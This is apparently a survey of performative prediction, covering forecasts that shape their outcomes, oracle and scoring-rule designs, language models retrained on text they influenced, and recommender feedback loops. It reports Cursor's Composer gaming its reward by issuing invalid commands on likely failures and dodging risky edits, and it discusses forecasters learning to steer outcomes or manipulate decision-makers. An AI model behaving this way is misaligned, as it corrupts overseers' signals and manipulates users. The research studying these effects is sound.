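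When there are only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response to the forecast within the limit.

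Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster only for low bias, so that it gains nothing by making the world more predictable. By that measure the honest concert forecast gets the best possible score, zero, and forecasts of 0 and 1 score worse. Bias cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from several outcomes under the same forecast, by taking the apparent error and subtracting the part that chance would produce. This is feasible for concerts but not for a single election.

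Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between several forecasts that would each be accurate if published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers withdraw their money if they expect one. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Repeated retraining would move the forecast away from 60%, to 10% if it started slightly below and to 90% if it started slightly above. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast under which the bank would probably survive.

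### How a forecaster could come to steer

Ordinary retraining would not lead the website to announce a certain sell-out, because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for the gain from changing those data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a broad class of systems that keep learning while in use. Such a system converges to performative stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data.

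Steering requires a process that compares forecasts by what happens after release. Suppose the website's owners run several versions, keep whichever has the lowest error and make slightly altered copies of it. Starting from 0.5, versions that forecast 0.45 or 0.55 have an expected error of 0.2485 instead of 0.25, so selection moves away from the honest forecast and ends at 0 or 1. Retraining uses the same measure of performance but moves toward the honest forecast. Krueger and colleagues produced this steering effect by adding an outer layer of training.

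*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen without anyone intending it. One is selection, including economic competition. A model might also learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data, which it could not influence, and then generalise badly to a setting it can influence. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual updating on errors.

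Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is the best-known informal account of the problem. A machine is meant only to predict accurately, but stocks rise when it forecasts that they will. The story explores whether a system that only minimises error would come to exploit this. It also raises the opposite worry, that anyone who earns money by predicting better than others can profit by causing events nobody else expects.

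John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine might have a world model containing an object called the Predict-O-Matic without treating that object as itself. That would make deliberate manipulation less likely, but the machine could still steer events. The website's retrained forecast moves ticket sales without any model of itself, and selection would favor a version that announced certain sell-outs whether or not it represented its own influence.

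### Option prices, hospitals and schools

The standard historical case is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for the fair price of an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who concluded that the model became true by shaping how traders behaved. Many models change what people do without becoming more accurate. MacKenzie reserves the term "Barnesian performativity" for cases like Black–Scholes–Merton, where using a model makes the world resemble it.

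A medical forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents it, and the prediction looks like a mistake. Someone who compared the two models on accuracy alone would therefore prefer the first, even though it led to harm.

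Wisconsin's public schools provide unusually good data on a forecast meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts. The state's Dropout Early Warning System scored each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and staff could use the scores to decide whom to help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyses almost a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The system sorted them well, with about 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

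These figures can't show whether the label changed anything, since students with different scores also differ in other ways. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students just on either side of the cut-off, who were alike except for the label. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The label may have made some forecasts wrong by helping students graduate on time, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

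One possible reason is that schools lacked the guidance or resources to act on the scores. The state advised them to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it did not prescribe what to do for those students and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also found that a student's school and district predicted graduation almost as well as the full set of individual data. Their explanation is that dropping out depends largely on conditions that a risk score does not change.

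The absence of detectable errors is poor evidence that a forecast had no influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape their data yet make predictions no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. Finding the influence requires comparing similar cases that received different predictions, as the Wisconsin researchers did. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting it through interventions, and warns that routinely updating a model without checking for such effects can worsen its performance.

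### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the incentive to steer altogether. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Theirs works like this:

1. The oracle gives an answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the oracle.
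3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is therefore rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, and those answers can't influence anybody. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram that shows the actual world beside the world in which nobody reads the answer. No causal path leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

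The main drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so it can be wrong once people do. If a concert would sell out 30% of the time without a forecast, the oracle forecasts 30%, even if publishing that figure raises the chance to 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and the actual profit was 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on the ones people read.

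*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions that will prove false once they have acted. An oracle can help them by describing the disaster that would happen if the public were not warned, so that they know what to prevent.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Only erased answers are scored, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored answers. Erasures must be genuine, so people have to do without the erased answer, however urgent it is, and can't put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's reply. The question must also have an answer that a machine can check. Asking whether a drug works is useful only if someone will test the drug even when the answer goes unread. *Counterfactual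 Planning* avoids real erasures by having them occur only in the oracle's planning model, so the design depends on that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes or no. The short list limits how much an answer can manipulate its readers, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, an oracle that picks one stock from a list could still make that stock rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely possibility would be enough to make it likely.

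### Setting forecasters against each other

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each possible response. If a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which response people choose, it doesn't change what would happen under any given response. Boeken and colleagues give a Covid example. Suppose cases rise only if the government doesn't impose distancing, and it imposes distancing only if it expects a rise. Any single forecast makes itself wrong, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be true whatever the government does.

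This gives forecasters a new way to manipulate decisions, because no one ever checks the forecast for the action not taken. Hudson, and Boeken and colleagues, both use an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance and plan B a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets plan A chosen and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives plan A a 20% chance and accurately gives plan B a 25% chance gets plan B chosen, and has an expected squared error of 0.19 because plan B's outcome is more predictable. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is only one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the plan that looks best.

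Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one the difference between its own score and the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_j$$

The forecasters' payments always add up to zero, so if choosing plan B makes forecasting easier for all of them, nobody gains. The decision-maker also judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives. A forecaster who makes plan A look worse than it is therefore can't lower its rating as long as another reports honestly, and one who exaggerates the merits of plan B loses to a rival who doesn't. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the truly preferred plan and gets honest forecasts for it. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly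 than taking away the incentive for it did.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters would know different things, and the rule rewards them for being right when others are wrong. A forecaster with some private way to influence events could therefore benefit by causing a surprise, as in Demski's story. Forecasts for rejected plans are also less reliable, because the basic rule only removes the reason to lie about them. When forecasters disagree, a decision-maker may not want to believe the most optimistic forecast. Averaging the forecasts is enough with two forecasters, under mild assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences, but with three or more it works only if the forecasters can coordinate or the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random.

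### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how the predictor learns. It describes Scientist AI, a design built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training is "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in the process rewards, penalises or selects a version because of what happens after people use its predictions. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers choose between versions using that dataset alone. In the concert example, this would rule out keeping whichever version had the lowest error after release.

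The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention whose consequences the Predictor can estimate like those of any other event. If several answers would come true, as in the bank run, a separate program chooses between them by explicit criteria. If none would, the program can pick one that comes close. Someone still has to write those criteria, but people can audit them, whereas with retraining the starting point would determine the answer.

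The design is also meant to keep the Predictor from picking up human goals by imitation. It records most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and treats whether the claim is true as a separate question. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which shows only that the company said so. The paper also describes how an agent built around the Predictor might propose a software patch, which would go ahead only if the predicted risks were below set thresholds. It presents this as a complement to testing and controlling the whole system.

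The safety argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with any given training loss, before training favours some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that $C$ is modest because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The paper does not measure either number on a working system. It lists requirements for a method of separating claims from facts but does not yet give a finished algorithm.

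The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, hazards that the data don't reveal, deliberate misuse, or interactions between Predictors. Outcomes observed after a release can also enter the dataset for a later training run, so a succession of Predictors could still move the world towards a stable point, as the retrained concert forecast did. Fans would still be buying tickets because of the forecasts, even though no Predictor had been rewarded for causing this.

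## Language models retrained on text they have influenced

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that its developers gather largely from the internet. Once people use the model, some of its writing ends up on the internet, where developers gather text for later models. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents for this reason. Training resembles perception because it changes the model to fit the text, and writing resembles action because it changes the text that later models have to fit.

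In 2023, developers trained a new generation of language models about once a year, and most effects of a model's output never reached its successor's training. Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to tighten this feedback loop, because companies want models that adapt quickly to new information. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their own predictions, even if nobody set out to make them more like agents.

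### How a model's output reaches its successors

Kulveit and colleagues list four ways a chatbot's output can influence later training data. Suppose a chatbot compares vaccines to a fire drill. A user might paste the explanation into a web page. A teacher might ask for a lesson plan built around the comparison and teach it, and pupils might then write about the lesson. Other software might take the chatbot's text as input and pass it on in an automated newsletter. People might also remember the comparison and repeat it in their own words. A filter that detects machine-written text might catch the web page and the newsletter, but not what the pupils wrote or what people repeated from memory.

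The slowest form of this feedback loop is training a new model on web text without removing what earlier models wrote. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) say in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this happened with GPT-3.5, whose training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and shared online. Kulveit has pointed to another sign, that other companies' models often call themselves ChatGPT unless their developers train them not to. But human writing about ChatGPT could also cause this.

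Text that a model has influenced can become its training data sooner if developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on its conversations with users. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks people on its free and paid personal plans whether it may use their chats and coding sessions to improve its Claude models. If they agree, it keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. The terms do not cover business customers.

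The fastest way to retrain a model on text it has influenced is to update it continuously from its own outputs and users' responses. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, comes close to this with its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. For an earlier system that suggests code as people type, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

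A model can also encounter its own output without retraining. Each word it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Web search can return pages the model has influenced, and a memory feature can carry notes from one conversation into another. In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan asked why this doesn't already close the loop. Kulveit replied that it does while the model is running, but that by default nothing from it feeds back into the weights. The model also got most of its understanding of the world from training in which it never acted, so it may represent the effects of its own actions inaccurately.

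### Selection without intention

Training strengthens the computations that help a model predict its training text. If many people repeat the fire-drill comparison, it appears more often in the next round of training data. A successor that already tends to produce the comparison will predict that text well, and training will strengthen the tendency. Training won't give the same reinforcement to an equally good comparison that nobody repeated. This process doesn't require the model to have a goal of spreading the comparison or to represent that it spread.

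This works only if successive models are similar enough to share the computation being strengthened, and if their outputs affect enough of the training data to matter. Kulveit and colleagues name both conditions. They consider a loop tighter when it runs faster, each version keeps more of the previous one's weights, and interactions make up more of the training data.

Training also has to reinforce the computation that caused the influence, which is harder to establish. A new model with no connection to the chatbot would learn the fire-drill comparison too, because it is common. Training would then have rewarded knowledge of a popular comparison rather than a tendency to make comparisons popular. It would reinforce that tendency only if the computation that made the text spread also helped predict the resulting text.

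The effect of retraining depends heavily on the share of text that a model affects. Suppose people write "crucial" in 10% of the places where "important" would also do, and a model writes it in 40%. If the model writes 5% of the next training text, the overall rate rises to 11.5%. A successor that merely fits this text will use "crucial" 11.5% of the time. If that successor writes 5% of the text for the following generation, the rate falls to 10.1%. The model's habit soon fades because people write the other 95%.

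The habit could last if something restored it in every generation. Suppose fine-tuning always raises the model's use of "crucial" by 30 percentage points above the rate in its training text. The overall rate then settles at 11.6% if the model writes 5% of that text and at 40% if it writes half. In the second case, the model's own rate is 70%. Filtering out machine-written text would reduce the model's share. Kulveit and colleagues say the slowest route requires unfiltered output, but they do not estimate how much of the training text models have written or influenced.

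Another doubt about the argument is whether a language model has anything fixed enough to restore the habit. Kulveit agreed with Filan that a model trained only to predict text has no equivalent of the fixed expectations that serve as goals in active inference, though it might still pull the world slightly towards what it has learned. Kulveit suggested that later training can fix some beliefs, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objected that fine-tuning seems unlikely to install anything fundamental, since people can undo a large model's safety fine-tuning for under $100. Kulveit accepted that fine-tuning is shallower than a person's built-in expectations, which are present throughout that person's learning. However, a shallow preference would be enough to maintain a habit like the overuse of "crucial", as long as developers instilled it again each time they retrained the model.

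A model's habit could also last if people adopted it, raising the human rate above 10%. Filtering would not prevent this, because people would have written the text.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Speech is a good place to look for this change, since people can't paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified the words that GPT models favour by having the models edit human texts and comparing the word counts before and after. They then tracked these words in 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. To estimate how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

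In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words the models most favoured, 28 rose relative to their estimates, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly fell. The researchers found no similar change when they repeated the test with earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, also found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences.

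Yakura and colleagues then tested whether talking to a chatbot could cause such a change. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot caused the difference, but a single session can't show how long the effect lasts.

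The later decline of "delve" is evidence against a simple runaway loop. Its use peaked around mid-2024, then dropped to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. People and developers may both correct a habit once they notice it. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

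Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language no longer provides training data that is independent of language models. Researchers had hoped that fresh human text would limit model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on earlier models' output. Human text is a weaker safeguard if people have already picked up a model's habits. The evidence so far covers a small set of words, such as "meticulous", and people's preference for these words is weak evidence that their opinions also follow a chatbot's.

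### Suggestions that make writing more alike

Writing assistants influence text more directly, because people can accept suggested words with a keystroke. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half of the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

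The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical pieces score 1. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse, though both shifts were small. The researchers also trained a program to identify a writer's country. Its accuracy on the emails fell from 83% without suggestions to 60% with them, even though the emails contained few obvious cultural references. Grammar correction didn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

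The change was clearer in how people wrote than in what they chose to write about. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Three Indian essays written with suggestions named sushi, compared with none written without them, but the share that chose Christmas barely changed, from 12.5% to 13.9%. Descriptions of Indian festivals and dishes became more generic with suggestions. Essays on Diwali written without them often described the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with them tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

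Accepted suggestions made up about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', which means much of the similarity came from GPT-4o's own words. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people kept writing this way once the suggestions stopped. The study is therefore evidence that models make new text more alike, which matters if developers later train on it, but not that models change how people write without them. The rise in similarity is also less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because they treat every pair of essays as independent even though each essay appears in many pairs.

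### The lock-in hypothesis

When a language model learns opinions from people who also learn from it, the influence of each on the other may be mistaken for independent confirmation. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this can leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ users and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement. The language model pools the users' beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$. Every user then combines their own measurements with the language model's answer, weighted by $\lambda_2$. The users don't realise that the answer already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

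Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each trip from the users to the language model and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by four, while each new measurement adds the same amount. Chance errors in the first few measurements soon outweigh all later ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If both weights are 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and the group converges on the truth.

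Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak, since with 100 users both weights need only be above 0.1. They also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the language model averages its users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. Users would then have to trust the model's answer more than their own judgment, regardless of how many users there were. The proof also leaves out people's ability to check facts and any sources of knowledge the language model may have other than its users.

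Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit younger generations. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions that started far apart converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one model played every part, the instructions set how far each person trusted the authority, and no new evidence was introduced. The convergence may partly reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises and defers.

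For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts about morality, politics and religion. If retraining on users' text narrows what users talk about, diversity should start falling faster when the site switches to a newer version of GPT.

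On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures changed in the same direction, but only two results were statistically significant. Overall, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 ones. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops happened. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities and manner as well as its training data, and any of these could change what people ask about. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that people have come to agree.

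### Credit for the influence

None of these studies tests whether training rewards a model for having influenced people. Corrêa and colleagues come closest to showing how it could. They consider a model whose users keep or share only its successful outputs, which developers then use to train the next version. They prove that this is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model with weights $\theta$ in the direction

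$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ to request $x$, and $R$ is the reward. If $R$ is 1 for outputs that users keep and 0 for the rest, the rejected outputs drop out of the average, which then points in the same direction as the update from ordinary training on the kept outputs. The users have in effect supplied a reward that no developer specified, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could work against a model's safety training.

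The researchers tested the process on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains. A program checked every solution, and they trained the next version on the shortest valid one for each puzzle. After five generations the model solved about three times as many puzzles in two of the domains and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

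Selection among a model's own outputs can therefore change its successors greatly. The checking program applied the same rules throughout, so no output could make it more lenient, but people's standards can change. Suppose an answer makes a user like confident prose more, and the user then keeps confident answers more often. The formula rewards each later answer for being kept, but it gives the first answer no extra credit for changing the user's taste. Confident answers would still become more common, because the users who select them have changed. This resembles the drift towards a performatively stable model more than a reward for steering.

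Composer's training shows how quickly a model can find unintended ways to raise a reward based on users' responses. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the reward. In both cases Composer changed which of its attempts counted against it, but there is no sign that it changed what users wanted.

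Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as agents take on tasks that last several hours and users judge the finished result instead of each edit. A reward for the finished result could also reinforce anything the agent did along the way that made the user more likely to approve.

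## How recommendation loops narrow what people choose

Most of a recommender's training data comes from people responding to what it showed them, so its feedback loop is tighter than that of most language models. The loop can narrow people's choices even if the recommender is myopic, meaning that its training counts only the immediate result of each recommendation. It has four steps:

1. The recommender estimates from past clicks how much a user likes each topic.
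2. It shows the user the topic with the highest estimate.
3. Seeing the topic makes the user like it a little more.
4. Engineers retrain the recommender on the new clicks, and the loop starts again.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 describe how the software works. Step 3 is an assumption about people, and most disagreement in this field is about whether it is true.

### A small preference that grows

Suppose a news app covers only politics and sport. A user's interest in politics is the chance that they click on a politics story when they see one, and their interest in sport is 1 minus that number. Ana starts with an interest in politics of 0.55, so the app shows her politics. Each story closes a tenth of the gap between her interest and 1. After $n$ stories, her interest is

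$$x_n = 1 - 0.45 \times 0.9^n$$

which comes to about 0.95 after 20 stories. If the app simply predicts that Ana will click every time, it is right 55% of the time at first and 95% of the time by the end. The app has learned nothing, but Ana has become easier to predict. Even if it keeps forecasting a 55% chance of a click, its expected squared error falls from 0.248 to 0.208, although 55% is now a poor description of her. Retraining would reduce the error to 0.052.

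Ben's interest in politics starts at 0.45. He slightly prefers sport, so the app shows him sport, and after 20 stories his interest in politics has dropped to about 0.05. The difference between the two users' interest in politics has grown from 0.10 to 0.89.

The app had no incentive to cause any of this, unlike a recommender trained on clicks over several months. The app would have made the same choices if people's tastes never changed.

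The loop can also make a wrong estimate come true. If a few chance clicks led the app to estimate Ana's interest in politics at 0.45, it would show her sport instead. After 20 sport stories, her interest in politics would be 0.07. Retraining would then confirm that she prefers sport, and nothing in the data would show that the original estimate was wrong.

### Narrowing, homogenisation and polarisation

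Narrowing is a loss of variety in one person's choices. Homogenisation is a growing similarity between different people's choices. The same app can produce either without the other, depending on where its users start and how it picks stories:

| Two users' interest in politics at the start | How the app picks stories | After 20 stories | Each user's variety | Difference between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
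| 0.55 and 0.45 | Best match | 0.95 and 0.05 | Falls | Grows |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | Best match | 0.95 and 0.96 | Falls | Shrinks |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | Alternates topics | 0.53 and 0.43 | Rises | Shrinks |

In the last row, the app changes people's tastes as much as it does in the others, but towards variety.

In research on politics, polarisation usually means that opinions move towards opposite extremes or that people increasingly dislike the other side. Ana and Ben's reading has diverged, but neither has necessarily changed their mind about anything. Even if the two topics were left-wing and right-wing commentary, their clicks would be only indirect evidence of their opinions.

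In *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) use "filter bubble" for an algorithm's selection of similar content and "echo chamber" for a social network whose members keep confirming each other's views. They stress that personalisation need not narrow what people see, since recommenders can also introduce new things, and users can search for themselves or change their interests for reasons other than the recommendations.

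### What the simulations assumed about taste

Early simulations of these loops produced narrowing or homogenisation under quite different assumptions about people. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, left out step 3. Their 100 simulated users had fixed tastes and knew fairly well what they liked, but they favoured items near the top of the list. They chose the item in first place over the one in tenth unless they liked the tenth more than six times as much. The recommender then treated these choices as evidence of taste.

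To measure homogenisation, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who each read ten articles, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, the researchers compared each result with that of an ideal recommender given everyone's true tastes.

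After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing, but users did not like their choices correspondingly more. This happened with all four ordinary recommenders, including one that ranked items by popularity and one that used people's social connections, but not with random recommendations. The users who benefited least from the system also tended to become the most similar to other users.

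Chaney and colleagues showed that behaviour can converge without a preference shift (a change in what a person wants caused by interacting with a system). Their simulated users would return to their own choices if the recommendations stopped. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence made users less alike and better off.

Recommendations can also become concentrated when tastes are fixed, if the recommender measures those tastes badly. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a recommender that matches people to what they like using only a noisy signal of their preferences. Suppose 30% of listeners prefer jazz and the rest prefer pop. If the noise follows the same bell curve for both groups, with a standard deviation as large as the gap between their average signals,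 the recommender suggests jazz to only 17% of listeners. Noise that differs between the groups can instead raise jazz's share of recommendations to as much as twice the share of listeners who prefer it.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) assume that tastes do change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item shifts slightly each time the user clicks on it or ignores it. For many items, clicking raises interest and ignoring lowers it. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens to the user's interest in any item the user keeps seeing. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further.

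The simulated recommenders showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Unless the recommender chose items at random, its recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster change than two that were still learning them, so greater accuracy made the problem worse. The fastest change came from a recommender with a long-term strategy, which picked items by how quickly the user's interest in them would grow.

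Random recommendations slowed the change but did not stop it. A constant supply of new items worked better, because the recommender could repeat items less often. When the recommender always showed what the user already liked most, though, new items also only slowed the change. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining continual random exploration with a pool of items that grows at a steady rate or faster.

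A simpler version of the model shows how much depends on the assumption about people. Suppose each showing of an item changes a user's interest from $\mu$ to

$$(1+k)\mu + b$$

If $k$ is positive, interest grows without limit if it starts above $-b/k$ and falls without limit if it starts below. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ however often the user sees the item. The news app is an example of the second case, with $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.1$ for the topic on display. Ana's interest settles at 1 because the app shows her only politics, and a more varied feed would keep it near the middle. If people instead got bored with a topic they saw too often, interest could settle well below 1 even without a more varied feed.

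In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues objected that Jiang and colleagues treated items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. How well the two lists match gives a score $s$, and a positive score means the user will probably like the item.

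Kalimeris and colleagues assume that a user's real taste is always more extreme than the recommender's estimate. For a moderately impressionable user and an item with a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the real chance is 79%. Once retraining raises the prediction to 79%, the real chance is 85%. For an item with a score of −0.5, the predicted chance is 38% and the real chance is 21%. They prove that retraining would stop changing the estimates only if the user had no preferences at all, and that any initial preference takes the system further from that state.

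This result follows closely from the assumption, since retraining can never catch up with a user who is always one step ahead. But the simulations also showed that a user with some initial liking for a problematic kind of item saw more and more of it, even when only 0.1% of items were of that kind. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a bridge. The loop slowed when the recommender updated its estimates more cautiously.

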